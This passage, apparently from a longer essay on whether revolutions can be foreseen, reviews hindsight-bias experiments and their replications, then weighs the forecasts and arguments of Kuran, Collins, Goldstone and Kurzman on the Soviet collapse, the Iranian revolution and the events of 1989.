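Most of those experiments come from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who studied what is now called hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how likely or foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel passages of about 150 words describing events they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in November 1814. According to the passage, the Gurkhas were few but brave, the country suited their raiding tactics, and the British officers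 "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

The students then estimated the probability of four outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups read it with a final sentence that presented a different outcome as what had happened. Since only one outcome could be true, three of these groups received false information. Each group had 20 students, and the table shows their average answers in per cent.

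| Outcome | Students who read only the passage | Students who read that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what really happened) | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four events, including a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. Being told that an outcome had occurred raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, whether or not the outcome was true.

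Being told the outcome also changed which facts the students thought mattered. In one set of students, those who did not know the outcome rated the relevance of the sentence about sharp reverses at an average of 4.28 on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.78 among those who had read of a British victory and 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory. Kuran thinks something similar happened with the Russian strikes.

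Only 2.1% of the students who had read an outcome gave it a probability of 100%, meaning they thought it had been inevitable. The experiment shows people moving towards seeing an outcome as inevitable, usually from a fairly low starting point. The historians Kuran describes have gone much further.

It can be reasonable to revise a probability after learning what happened. In Fischhoff's example, someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four such wars has good reason to rate their chances higher after hearing of another Gurkha victory. Fischhoff therefore told 80 other students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The right answer was what uninformed students had actually said, but on average the 80 students rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher. In a third experiment, people who knew the outcome overestimated what others had known without it,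 which is the error Kuran finds in historians of revolution.

These experiments compared different groups of students, whereas Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested how well people remembered their own predictions. In 1972, before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow, they asked Israeli students for the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months later, they asked the students without warning to recall their original answers, or to reconstruct them if they could not. They then asked which of the events the students believed had happened.

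About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after months. The students showed a much weaker tendency to remember giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened. The researchers fitted lines to the typical answers. According to those lines, a student who had given an event a 20% chance would remember giving it about 61% if they thought it had happened and about 20% if they thought it had not.

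The students later reported that a tenth of the events they had given no chance had happened. But hardly any of the events they remembered rating as unlikely had happened, a result Fischhoff and Beyth describe as a relatively "surprise-free past".

None of these students had to fear a revolutionary tribunal. People who say they opposed a fallen government earlier than they did may therefore be sincere, and a historian cannot correct for the error by interviewing only honest witnesses.

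### How large the effect is

Blank, Musch and Pohl, in *Hindsight Bias*, reviewed thirty years of research and counted more than 150 journal articles and book chapters on hindsight bias. Many of these studies found the bias, but it is usually modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. Its size varied with how familiar people were with the task, and questions about almanac facts could produce unusually large effects. The results also suggested that the bias comes mainly from how people process information, and much less from a wish to look clever.

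Recent attempts to repeat the 1975 study have produced conflicting results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome, with 890 people. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a successful replication with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The same team repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

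FORRT also lists two failed replications. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians, having registered their plan in advance. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12. The reported confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on that figure, so there may be a misprint. Pinto (2024) also measured depressive symptoms and reported the result in almost the same words. The two may describe the same data, in which case they count as one failure.

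If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.60 means that, about 66 times in 100, a person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a person who doesn't know it will. With an effect of 0.12, this happens about 53 times in 100, and with no effect it would happen 50 times.

A bias of this size alone is unlikely to make a revolution that nobody expected seem inevitable, so Kuran's case depends on the exposed grievances and the rewritten pasts as well. The experiments may also be a poor guide to historians, who know far more than students with a 150-word passage but have usually lived with the outcome for years. Kuran notes that trained subjects reduced the bias without eliminating it, and the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes experiments in which people briefed on such biases could not compensate for them.

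### Tocqueville's paradox

Kuran's best example of a careful historian is Tocqueville, who based his book on the French Revolution almost entirely on documents written before it. He read the minutes of the Estates and provincial assemblies, the instructions that voters gave their deputies, and the government's confidential files. When he used a later source, he checked whether it departed from the earlier facts. Yet even Tocqueville, who knew the revolution had surprised the world, wrote that chance "played no part whatever" in its outbreak.

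Old documents protect historians from accounts revised after the fact, because nobody in 1788 could adjust a complaint to fit the events of 1789. They protect less well against the historian's own knowledge of what happened next. Tocqueville knew which complaints had come to matter when he chose what to copy out. The students who read about the Gurkhas all had the same passage, but they disagreed about which sentences were important, depending on the ending they had been given.

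Kuran agrees that a revolution can develop over a long time and still surprise everyone. But he thinks chance plays a part, since in his model a society can stay close to revolt until some event sets it off.

### Whether the revolution could have been avoided

If people would feel that a revolution had been inevitable whether or not it was, their feeling is no evidence either way. In the Gurkha experiment, students who had read of a Gurkha victory judged it more likely, though no such victory occurred. But an unreliable feeling may still be correct. Because experiments on hindsight only test how people judge events, Kuran needs evidence about the revolution itself to show that it was avoidable.

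People who think a revolution was coming can also reply that the revolution itself is evidence of how likely it was. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten calm-looking regimes is brittle and has a 30% chance of falling in any year, while the other nine are solid and each have a 1% chance. An observer who cannot tell them apart should put the risk for each at 3.9%. If one of them then falls, there is a 77% chance that it was brittle, so the observer should now estimate that its risk that year was about 23%.

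That is a sixfold increase, and the reasoning is correct. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) instead locates the bias in people's failure to realise how much seeing an event has changed their view of the world. In this example, the bias would be claiming that the observer should have said 23% all along. Even 23% is far from inevitable.

Kuran's stronger reply is to name events that could have gone differently. The Shah might have used force consistently, or the usual regiments might have been in Petrograd. In a note, he suggests that the Shah might have prevented the revolution by exploiting divisions among the clergy, since Ayatollah Shariatmadari opposed key features of Khomeini's version of Islamic rule. But he introduces this idea with the words "in retrospect", and after a revolution it is as easy to imagine how it could have been avoided as to imagine what caused it.

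Evidence from before the outcome is worth more. The historian Mary Elise Sarotte writes that by 9 October 1989 the authorities in Leipzig had mobilised 8,000 men, including police, soldiers and Stasi (secret police), and had told hospitals to prepare beds. So they thought bloodshed was a real possibility that evening. But shooting demonstrators might not have saved the regime for long.

The best argument for inevitability is that if one cause had been missing, another would have had the same effect. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, wrote, "In default of Napoleon, another would have been found." Kuran objects that nobody knows what produces a great leader, so nobody can be sure that one will appear when needed. A gifted leader might also join the government and rescue it.

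Engels's argument is more convincing for small triggers than for leaders. Food queues, lockouts and clumsy policing are common, but a leader who can appeal to clerics, communists and the poor at the same time is rare. If a vulnerable society had a 10% chance each year of an event large enough to set off a revolution, its chance of avoiding one for thirty years would be only about 4%. A revolution would then be nearly inevitable, though nobody could predict the year. But if the society was vulnerable for only three years, because a war ended or the police regained their confidence, the chance of a revolution would be about 27%. Whether a revolution was bound to happen therefore depends on how long the society would have stayed vulnerable and how often suitable triggers occur. A historian has to estimate both from the country's history.

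## The case that collapse can be foreseen from structural causes

The sociologist Randall Collins thinks an analyst can judge in advance whether a state is heading for collapse, without knowing what its citizens privately think. In his paper for the 1995 symposium in the *American Journal of Sociology*, he argued that such a forecast needs a theory linking conditions to outcomes and data showing which conditions hold in the country concerned. Someone who noticed in 1980 that Soviet growth was slowing, and assumed the trend would continue, would have had data but no theory. The belief that oppressive states always fall is a theory of a sort, but Collins considers it plainly false. His main evidence that prediction is possible is his own forecast that the Soviet empire would break up.

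### The theory behind the forecast

Collins published the theory in 1978. He explains in *Geopolitics in an Era of Internationalism* (Collins 2002) that he developed it by tracing in historical atlases how states had grown and shrunk in China and around the Mediterranean and the Middle East since ancient times. He therefore did not design it around the Soviet Union. He defines a state's power as its ability to bring more military force to any point inside its borders than a rival can.

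The Polish philosopher Krzysztof Brzechczyn, in *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu* ("On two forecasts of the fall of real socialism"), sets out the theory as five principles:

- Richer and more populous states expand at the expense of smaller and poorer ones. Total output matters here, and income per head does not.
- States with few neighbours and natural frontiers, which Collins calls marchland states, have an advantage over states with rivals on many sides.
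- States in the middle that face several enemies at once tend to break up, as medieval Germany and Italy did.
- When a marchland state confronts a central one, it absorbs it or turns it into a buffer.
- An empire disintegrates when military control costs more than its resources allow. Ruling foreign peoples makes this worse, because it stirs up national hostility and lowers the army's morale.

Overextension connects geography with revolution. The further an army operates from home, the more of its resources go to transport. Military costs have historically made up most of what states spend and owe, so an expensive frontier causes a budget crisis at home, and officials and property owners quarrel over who should pay. Rulers also lose legitimacy when their military is weak. Collins adds that empires take centuries to grow but tend to collapse within a few years.

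He explains the rise and fall of Chinese dynasties in the same way. A state that united the valleys of the Yellow River and the Yangtze was far richer than its neighbours, and it expanded until its armies were so far from home that they cost more and achieved less. Tax revolts and banditry followed, and the centre broke up. Eventually a state on the edge grew strong enough to reunite it.

### What Collins forecast, and when

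For centuries Russia had the advantages of a marchland state. Moscow began as a small principality near the north-eastern edge of Russian settlement, with fewer neighbours than its rivals, and absorbed the other Russian lands between about 1390 and 1520. Siberia later protected its rear. Collins argued that the Soviet Union lost this position after the Second World War, when it faced hostile powers on several sides.

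The Soviet Union's opponents also had greater resources. According to the figures Collins used for the 1970s, the Soviet Union and its allies had 478 million people, against 493 million in the United States and the rest of NATO and 960 million in China. The Soviet bloc produced $1,027 billion a year, against NATO's $3,815 billion, and had 5.5 million soldiers facing 9.3 million.

Collins concluded that Russia would eventually break into smaller states, and that the breakup would start only after a military defeat or political crisis but then gather speed. He expected the country to split along the borders of the Soviet republics, because each already had a government on paper that could become a real one if Moscow weakened. In 1991 the Soviet Union split along those borders.

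Collins was less accurate about the date. He lectured on the forecast in 1980, at Yale and elsewhere. Brzechczyn reports that liberals who hoped for disarmament disliked its military reasoning, and that Russian dissidents did not want to hear that the Soviet Union was weak. The essay appeared in 1986, three years before the Berlin Wall opened, as *The future decline of the Russian Empire*, a chapter in Collins's book *Weberian Sociological Theory*.

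Collins (2004), in *The Uses of Counter-Factual History*, recalls saying in 1980 that the Soviet empire would collapse in the next 30 to 50 years, and calls this "correct but temporally imprecise". But in the passage of the printed essay that Brzechczyn translates, Collins expects the Russian empire to fragment during the twenty-first and twenty-second centuries. According to the chapter's summary, geopolitical patterns take at least fifty years, and up to several centuries, to have an effect. The shorter period may refer to the first crisis and the longer one to the complete break-up. Either way, a reader who relied on the printed essay would have foreseen the collapse but expected it much later.

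One correct forecast is also weak evidence for a theory. Sanderson (1995), writing to an academic mailing list, agreed that Collins had forecast the collapse but thought this might have been luck and doubted that Collins's explanation was right.

Brzechczyn's comparison of Collins with the Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak gives a good reason to take this doubt seriously. Nowak forecast the fall of socialism at about the same time as Collins, but from very different premises. In Nowak's theory, conflict between rulers and citizens drives change, even when the citizens' revolutions fail. He held that citizens are peaceful when the state controls little of what they do, revolt when it controls a good deal, and become quiet again when it controls so much that they can no longer organise. Collins, by contrast, expected the state to break down before the people acted. Since both men forecast the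 same event, the fact that it happened is not enough to determine which of them had the right explanation.

In *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*, Tsirel (2017) concludes that Collins identified an important cause of the collapse but not the most important one. Tsirel gives more weight to Marxist doctrine, which required socialist countries to outperform capitalist ones economically.

### Forecasts that are right to within decades

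Collins thinks this imprecision is unavoidable. From his survey of changing borders, he estimated that a shift in resources takes 30 to 50 years to change the structure of states. Within that period, his theory cannot predict what will happen. Germany, for example, became the strongest state in continental Europe in the nineteenth century, but people still considered France the leading power for decades. Analysts also often lack data on the conditions that matter.

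Collins compares these causes to the weather. If one storm does not bring down the leaves, several will, so the total amount of stormy weather matters more than the details of any one storm.

Such a forecast is of little use for predicting collapse in a particular year. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a state will collapse within fifty years, and has no reason to think one year more dangerous than another. The chance of collapse in any given year, if it has not already happened, is about 4.5%. A West German official deciding in 1988 whether to prepare for reunification would have learned very little from such a forecast.

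Kuran could accept all of it, since he denies only that anyone can know when a revolution will come. Collins goes further than Kuran's concession that some countries are at greater risk than others, because he named a country and the borders along which it would split. But his forecast covered such a long period that, if the Soviet Union had still existed in 2005, nobody could yet have said he was wrong.

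### Who gets the credit

Kuran complains that people who look back at a revolution credit it to great forces and overlook expectations and accidents. In his 1995 paper, Collins makes almost the opposite complaint. Because power changes hands in a few days while huge crowds fill the streets, observers conclude that the will of the people brought the government down. Collins thinks the government had already lost much of its ability to resist, and that the crowds came at the end of a long process. According to the publisher's description of *Macrohistory* (Collins 1999), he holds that revolutions start at the top, in the state's financial strains, rather than with discontent below.

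In the essay he published in 1986, Collins had already rejected a popular uprising as the likely cause of a Soviet collapse. He thought surveillance and indoctrination had crushed the dissidents and led most people to accept the official ideology. He expected strong separatist movements to emerge only after the central government had broken down.

Both complaints are plausible, and the mental shortcuts Kuran describes could produce either mistake. Crowds are easier to remember than budget deficits, so people who rely on what comes to mind will give the crowds too much credit. People who expect a great event to have a great cause could settle on either a fiscal crisis or a million people in a square. To decide between Kuran and Collins, a historian needs to know what the government could still have done when the crowds came out.

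### Two kinds of revolution

In a 2013 essay, reposted on a blog as *Homage to Randall Collins* (2014), Collins separates revolutions driven mainly by crowds from those that begin with a failing state. He calls the first kind tipping-point revolutions, in which crowds grow until the rulers lose their nerve and almost everyone joins the opposition. He uses "tipping point" for that moment, without the exact meaning it has in Kuran's model.

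His model case is Paris in February 1848. The government had banned a banquet planned as part of a campaign to give more people the vote, and a crowd gathered despite the 30,000 troops sent to enforce the ban. The next day a nervous soldier's gun went off by accident, other soldiers started firing, and 50 people died. The crowd grew bolder, and within three days of the first gathering the king had fled. The unity didn't last, and in June the workers of Paris rose again. This time the army kept its discipline and crushed them within five days, with 10,000 people killed or wounded.

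In a state-breakdown revolution, the state first runs out of money, usually because of war, and can no longer pay its officials. The people who run the state then need money from the economic elite, who benefit from the regime but refuse to pay for it. Neither side can force a solution. A mass movement gets its opportunity only after this deadlock, when the state cannot enforce order. Collins's examples include England in 1640, France in 1789 and Russia in 1917. Because the new rulers inherit the same empty treasury, they have to rebuild the state, and the changes they make tend to last.

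A tipping point and a state breakdown can occur together. Collins describes the fall of the Tsar in February 1917 as a crowd-driven tipping point, but says that war debts and pressure from Russia's allies to keep fighting turned it into a deeper revolution. In 1905, by contrast, the government was not paralysed, and it put down the revolution after months of enthusiasm for reform. Collins thinks tipping-point revolutions are far more common than state breakdowns but usually achieve much less.

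Collins applies both ideas to Eastern Europe in 1989. The regime changes in Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Germany were relatively easy tipping-point revolutions. They had lasting effects because the Soviet Union, on which those regimes depended, was itself breaking down. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, was trying to reduce military commitments and gave up Eastern Europe. In Kuran's terms, this made it less dangerous to join the opposition. Kuran's theory explains why so many people came out once the danger had fallen, and Collins adds an explanation of why it fell.

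Collins's example of a tipping-point revolution that failed is Beijing in 1989. On 17 May more than a million residents marched in support of student hunger strikers. People demonstrated in 400 other cities, and some local party committees openly backed the movement. The party's leaders met outside Beijing, removed the few who disagreed and declared martial law on 19 May. When crowds blocked the army's convoys, the leaders withdrew the troops and sent in more reliable units. By 4 June the army had retaken the centre of the city. Collins cites estimates of 400 to 800 civilians killed, along with about 50 soldiers and police. He concludes that a government aware of tipping points can stop one by keeping the opposition from gathering momentum.

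But Collins knew how the crisis had ended. In mid-May, few people outside the leadership can have known whether it would stay united. If it had split, scholars could have cited its weeks of hesitation as evidence that the state had been paralysed all along. The theory becomes circular if the only evidence that a state was breaking down is that it fell. To avoid this, an analyst has to measure the state's finances and the divisions in its elite before the crowds appear.

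### Goldstone on 1989

The sociologist Jack Goldstone, whose work Collins draws on, claims in the subtitle of his essay *Predicting Revolutions* that people could and should have foreseen the revolutions of 1989–91 in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The Stanford research centre CASBS lists a printing from 2000 on its page *Jack Goldstone*.

Goldstone takes the general signs he looks for from *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World*, his study of state crises between 1500 and 1850. They include population growth, many young people, rapid urbanisation, divisions among elites and a state that is running out of money. He reasons that every society must find places for its next generation. The state must recruit officials and raise taxes, elites must keep their positions, and ordinary people need land or work. If the population changes and these arrangements do not adapt, all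 three may come under strain at once. An analyst can find most of this in censuses and budgets, which people have less reason to falsify than their opinions of the government, though governments do sometimes publish false statistics.

In *Social Structure in the Explanation and Prediction of Social Discontinuities*, Goldstone (2018) writes that his theory is better at showing where risks are growing over a long period than at predicting the year of a crisis. He compares it to earthquake science, where measuring the stress along a fault shows where the danger is increasing but not when the earthquake will come.

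He also thinks that serious conflict usually needs both a vulnerable society and a trigger that changes how people see the risks or shifts alliances. Tunisia had an old and corrupt regime, constant police harassment and many educated young people without work. The uprising started after a fruit vendor set himself on fire. His clan continued his protest and spread the news, which reached organisations in the cities through social media. Kuran could accept most of this account.

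If "foreseen" means that scholars could have seen the danger growing, Goldstone may well be right about 1989. But he made the claim after the revolutions, so hindsight bias may have affected it. A fair test would apply the same indicators to every country, including those that stayed calm, using only figures available in, say, 1985. Statistical models of political instability attempt something similar.

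### Which causes do the work

Neither Kuran nor Collins thinks that discontent is enough to bring down a government, and neither claims to know in advance when a revolution will happen. They disagree about whether a government has to be failing before a crowd can overthrow it.

In Kuran's model, the society with a tipping point of 0.2 could go over to the opposition even if the treasury were full. Officials and police officers can falsify their preferences too, so a state that looks united may not be. Collins would expect a revolt against a solvent state to fail, or to change little if it succeeded.

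Iran is the hardest case for Collins. The Shah had not lost a war and still had income from oil. By Collins's account, a crowd that overthrew such a government should have achieved little, but the Iranian revolution replaced a monarchy with clerical rule that lasted for decades. Collins could answer that the fall in oil revenue after 1975 was a fiscal crisis. But Kuran's comparison with Turkey, Brazil and India suggests that a theory that counted every such shock as a breakdown would predict far too many revolutions.

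The Soviet Union is a harder case for Kuran. Gorbachev tried to reduce military commitments before the mass protests in Eastern Europe, and Collins had identified the pressure behind this years earlier without knowing people's private preferences. Kuran can reply that Collins's theory does not explain why one retreat by Moscow brought down so many governments within months. Collins observes that empires collapse quickly, but his principles don't explain why they lose their remaining supporters so fast. The speed is easier to understand if much of that support was pretence.

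Charles Tilly, the third main contributor to the 1995 symposium, thought the search for a general theory of revolution would fail. According to the review article *Revolutions*, he wanted scholars to look for mechanisms that combine differently in different cases. If Tilly is right, whether the state or the crowd matters more may vary from case to case, and the Iranian and Soviet regimes may have fallen for different reasons.

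Some of what Collins needs to know is also hidden in the way Kuran describes. Collins says that in a fiscal crisis the army, police and officials can no longer enforce order because they are disaffected. Disaffection is harder to detect than a deficit, because a soldier who has decided not to shoot has good reason to keep quiet until he receives the order. The Tsar's government could see that untrained recruits were guarding Petrograd, but perhaps not even the recruits knew whether they would fire on a crowd until they faced one.

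## The case that nothing was settled until people acted

The sociologist Charles Kurzman thinks that most Iranians in 1978, much like the recruits in Petrograd, did not know what they would do until they had to do it, so no observer could have known either. This is a more radical claim than Kuran's. Kurzman also thinks it undermines the explanations scholars give afterwards, including structural ones like Collins's.

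Kurzman's *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (2004) sets out the argument in six steps, starting from the premise that every explanation of a revolution implies something about what people thought and felt. Explaining a revolt by inequality, for instance, implies that enough people felt deprived or frustrated, even if they were not aware of it. People's own accounts of their thoughts and feelings are therefore a test of the explanation. A scholar may reject these accounts, but only with other evidence about people's state of mind.

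### Interviews in Istanbul

According to a profile in Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, Iran refused Kurzman a visa in 1989, so he went to Istanbul, where Iranian importers and tourists came to shop. He approached strangers there and conducted more than 100 interviews. Ten years later, at a conference in Iran, he found a shelf of newly released documents in a Tehran bookshop, including the secret police's notes on opposition meetings and the memoirs of clerics and liberal politicians.

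Iranians who could afford to travel to Istanbul were not a cross-section of the country, and they had known for a decade how the revolution ended. They were probably not exaggerating their confusion, since hindsight bias tends to erase memories of surprise. Their accounts of their motives are more doubtful, because by 1989 Iranians had lived through purges and a long war with Iraq, and anyone who regretted marching had a reason to say that the crowd had carried them along.

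Documents from 1978 do not have this problem, but somebody chose which ones to publish. Kurzman quotes one collection of secret police reports that came from the new government's intelligence ministry.

### Guessing what others would do

Kurzman next argues that confusion dominates the experience of revolution. He distinguishes confusion from ordinary uncertainty, such as that of a football fan who does not know who will win on Saturday but knows the rules of the game. People are confused, in his sense, when they realise that the rules have changed.

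The writer Mahmud Golabdareh'i described a night when his brother made a phone call and then warned their mother that people would be shot from rooftops and helicopters the next day. His mother cried and he could not sleep. On 6 February 1979, a few days before the monarchy fell, a newspaper columnist reported that people in Tehran talked only about whether the government would resign or fight. Khomeini's representatives in the city kept no minutes of their meetings, because they thought the state might still be able to punish them.

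Experienced politicians were no surer that the revolution would succeed. On 22 October 1978 Mehdi Bazargan, a liberal who had opposed the Shah for years, visited Khomeini near Paris and urged him to accept the Shah's offer of free elections the following summer. Khomeini refused and insisted victory was close. Bazargan thought him hopelessly naive about the Americans but admired his certainty.

In the third step, people in this position act mainly on their guesses about what others will do. The secret police reported in November 1978 that "everyone is asking everyone what is going to happen". One man told Kurzman that he had gone to a demonstration only to look, and joined when he saw how many people were there. Many shop owners and workers decided whether to obey Khomeini's strike orders by watching their neighbours. Some shopkeepers displayed his photograph because they expected young revolutionaries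 to smash any window without one. This was preference falsification in favour of the side that was about to win.

Khomeini called for a rebellion in 1977 but got little response. Yee (2010), reviewing Kurzman's *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran*, quotes his figure that more than a tenth of the country marched on 10 and 11 December 1978. Kurzman thinks people joined in such numbers once they believed the movement could win, and that this belief helped make it true. He also cites surveys of a Dutch union movement, West German opponents of nuclear power and the East German protesters of 1989. In all three, people who expected a larger turnout were more likely to take part.

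Kuran could agree with all of this, and some of Kurzman's witnesses gave accounts that seem to fit his argument. A worker at a cement factory spoke up once he was certain that people were against the Shah. An anonymous demonstrator said that after September 1978 people lost their fear and "expressed their inside on the outside".

### Hidden preferences and unformed ones

Kuran and Kurzman disagree over Kurzman's fourth step, that people's guesses and responses can change quickly in ways that neither they nor observers can predict. Kurzman accepts that some Iranians had been hiding their opposition, but adds that others came to want something they had not wanted before. A left-wing woman marched with millions of others and decided that Islam was a great religion because it made everything possible. A man in Tehran said that his wife, who a year earlier had cared mostly about clothes and cosmetics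 from London, had become an Islamist activist.

Bazargan is Kurzman's best-documented example, but an ambiguous one. In early September 1978 he still favoured a constitutional monarchy and said that religious scholars could not run a government. In October he sided with Khomeini. He may have changed his mind about clerical rule, or he may have concluded that Khomeini now offered the only way to get rid of the Shah. Other Iranians gave reasons like the second. A banker said in 1978 that he supported Khomeini "for now", and a protester said that he hated Khomeini but hated the Shah more. The options open to these people had changed more than their preferences had.

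Kuran's and Kurzman's theories imply different answers to three questions that Kurzman proposes for a hypothetical survey of Iranians. The survey takes place in the summer of 1978, a month before the protests grew large, and everyone answers truthfully because they trust that their answers will stay secret.

| Question | If Kuran is right | If Kurzman is right |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want the Shah to go? | Far more people say yes than show it in public | Some people say yes in secret, but many who will later march say no |
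| How many others would have to protest before you joined? | People can give a number, though it may be very high | Many say that they do not know, or that it depends |
| Do you expect the protests to get that big? | Most say no, because others are hiding their views | Most say no or have no idea |
| The same questions three months later | The first answer has hardly changed, the second only if joining has become safer or more rewarding, and the third has changed | All the answers may have changed |

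Under Kuran's version of the results, an analyst could work out how close Iran was to its tipping point, but not when an event would push it over. Kurzman's version would leave the analyst with no basis for even that estimate, even though nobody had lied.

Kurzman asks himself the second question. He can say roughly how many people would have to be going before he joined a march in Washington, because he knows what such marches are like and does not expect anyone to shoot at him. But he cannot say what he would do in an American revolution, because it would depend on what the leaders believed, which side each of his relatives took, and how much he trusted the friend who whispered that everybody was going to be there.

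Nobody carried out such a survey in Iran. In *De la question de l'imprévisibilité des révolutions* (2003), the French sociologist François Chazel offers some evidence from Leipzig that preferences change during a revolt. In October and early November 1989 the demonstrators wanted a democratic East Germany and chanted "We are the people". From late November they increasingly wanted to join West Germany, and the chant became "We are one people". Chazel says this shift began before the make-up of the crowd had changed much, and he concludes that Kuran is wrong to treat private preferences as fixed. Kuran could reply that many demonstrators had wanted reunification all along and had waited until it was safe to say so.

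### Prediction made backwards

Kurzman's fifth step is that explaining a revolution means predicting it after the fact. Saying that certain conditions caused it implies that anyone who had known of them beforehand would have expected something like it. In his view, social scientists' profession is to recast surprising events as ones that were to be expected.

Kurzman illustrated this in December 2022, during the protests that followed the death of Mahsa Amini, a young woman whom the police had detained for not wearing "proper" hijab. In *How would we know if we were witnessing a revolution in Iran*, he predicted how experts would explain either outcome. If the government fell, they would point to the collapsed economy, the suppression of competitive elections and a younger generation that did not share the ruling ideology. If it survived, as it did, they would say that the protesters had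 no leader like Khomeini, that strikes had not touched oil revenue and that the security forces had stayed loyal.

This neatly demonstrates Kuran's claim that any outcome can look inevitable later. But the reasons on both sides were not necessarily equally strong. Kurzman wrote in the same article that revolutions are rare and that failure is usually a safe bet, which was a correct forecast.

In the sixth step he argues that what people went through may disprove the explanations. He takes the usual ones for Iran and looks for signs that Iranians were acting on the causes they name:

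- The Shah's liberalisation encouraged liberals to organise in 1977, but he cracked down that November. The protests spread in 1978, when people still feared the police.
- Some scholars think the mosques gave the opposition a ready-made network. Kurzman found that senior clerics often kept protesters out, and that the radicals had to take most of the mosques over during the revolution.
- Shi'i Islam supposedly prepared people for martyrdom. Self-described fanatics told him that they had run away when the security forces arrived.
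- Economic hardship should have brought out those it hurt most, but recent migrants to the cities, such as construction workers, were slow to join.

The evidence on liberalisation is also a problem for Kuran, who thought the Shah's reforms had made opposition less risky. Kuran can still argue that opposition became safer as more people joined it.

Kurzman generalises from these failures. He asks why, if any cause was strong enough to bring down the regime, Iranians worried about what would happen next. He suggests that no new explanation will succeed either, and proposes "anti-explanation", which means reconstructing what people experienced without claiming that it was to be expected. He admits that he cannot establish this from Iran alone.

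The generalisation does not follow. Each of the four causes may have contributed even if none was enough. A cause can also work without the people it affects knowing about it, as Kurzman's own comparison of mass protest to a bank run shows. No bank keeps enough cash to pay all its customers at once, and no government has enough police to control everybody at once. The frightened depositors in the queue do not know whether the bank will survive, but its lack of cash still explains why it fails.

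Kurzman considers a real example of this kind, from the sociologist Francesca Polletta. American students who joined the civil rights sit-ins of the early 1960s said that the movement had spread like a fever, although activists had organised extensively beforehand. Kurzman replies that people decide more consciously the further they are from their routines, so they are less likely to be following a pattern without noticing it. That is plausible for a decision to march, but it has no bearing on how many police the government had.

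### Small causes with large effects

Nikki Keddie, a historian of Iran, also thinks that nobody could have predicted the revolution, but she still tries to explain it. Many critics said that American diplomats would have foreseen it if they had found out what Iranians were thinking. Keddie (1995), in *Can Revolutions be Predicted*, replies that the many American scholars doing research in Iran in the 1970s, whom she calls the best "control group", did not predict anything like it either. The comparison shows that contact with Iranians was not enough to foresee the revolution, though scholars studying other things may never have asked the right questions.

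Chazel credits Keddie with helping to launch the idea that events with drastic results need not have equally large causes. As Kurzman reports her argument, a revolution may grow out of tiny initial causes and countless later turning points, much as a hurricane does. Meteorologists cannot forecast a hurricane far in advance, but with enough information they could trace one back to its calm beginnings. Keddie thinks historians can trace revolutions back in the same way and find out why one country had a revolution when others did not.

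Her claim is compatible with fixed thresholds. In Granovetter's second crowd, one more stone would have set off a riot of 100 people, and anyone with a list of the thresholds could have explained it afterwards. She is therefore closer to Kuran than to Kurzman. But the condition that historians have enough information is hard to meet, because small causes are the most likely to leave no record, and a historian who finds a promising one cannot rerun the year without it.

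### Dispositions and warning signs

People who act on guesses about others still have dispositions. Granovetter defined a threshold by what a person would do, and people can have one without being able to state it. The man who went to the demonstration only to look might have gone home if he had found fifty people there. Even a sudden conversion may depend on a stable trait, such as being easily impressed by large crowds. Kurzman's point that people predict their own behaviour badly is a good reason to distrust surveys, but it does not prove that people had no thresholds.

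His best reply is that no single number would capture such a disposition, because so much depends on who else is going. Suppose each of two brothers will march if the other does and stay at home if the other does not. A perfect survey would record these settled dispositions, but no one could predict from it whether the brothers will march, because their answers are consistent with both of them marching and with neither marching.

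A crowd can be predictable even if its individual members are not. If 1,000 people each had an even chance of joining a protest and decided separately, the number who joined would fall between about 470 and 530 roughly 95 times in 100. But this calculation holds only if people decide separately, and Iranians were watching what others did.

A more damaging objection is that confusion during a crisis does not rule out warning signs before it. Goldstone thinks the revolutions of 1989 were foreseeable, but he gave much the same answer as Kurzman when asked about protests in Iran in RFE/RL's *Iran Is At The 'Beginning Of A Revolutionary Moment'*. "Nobody knows at this point," he said of whether the government could gather enough force to contain them. An analyst can hold that view of a crisis and still think population figures and state finances show which countries are likely to have one.

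Such signs were a poor guide to Iran before 1978, however. Kurzman (1996), in *Structural Opportunity and Perceived Opportunity in Social-Movement Theory*, reports that the monarchy was not vulnerable by several objective measures. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, who had based her theory of social revolutions on France, Russia and China, conceded that the events leading to the Shah's overthrow challenged her expectations about what causes such revolutions (quoted in *Skocpol on the 1979 revolution in Iran*, 2014).

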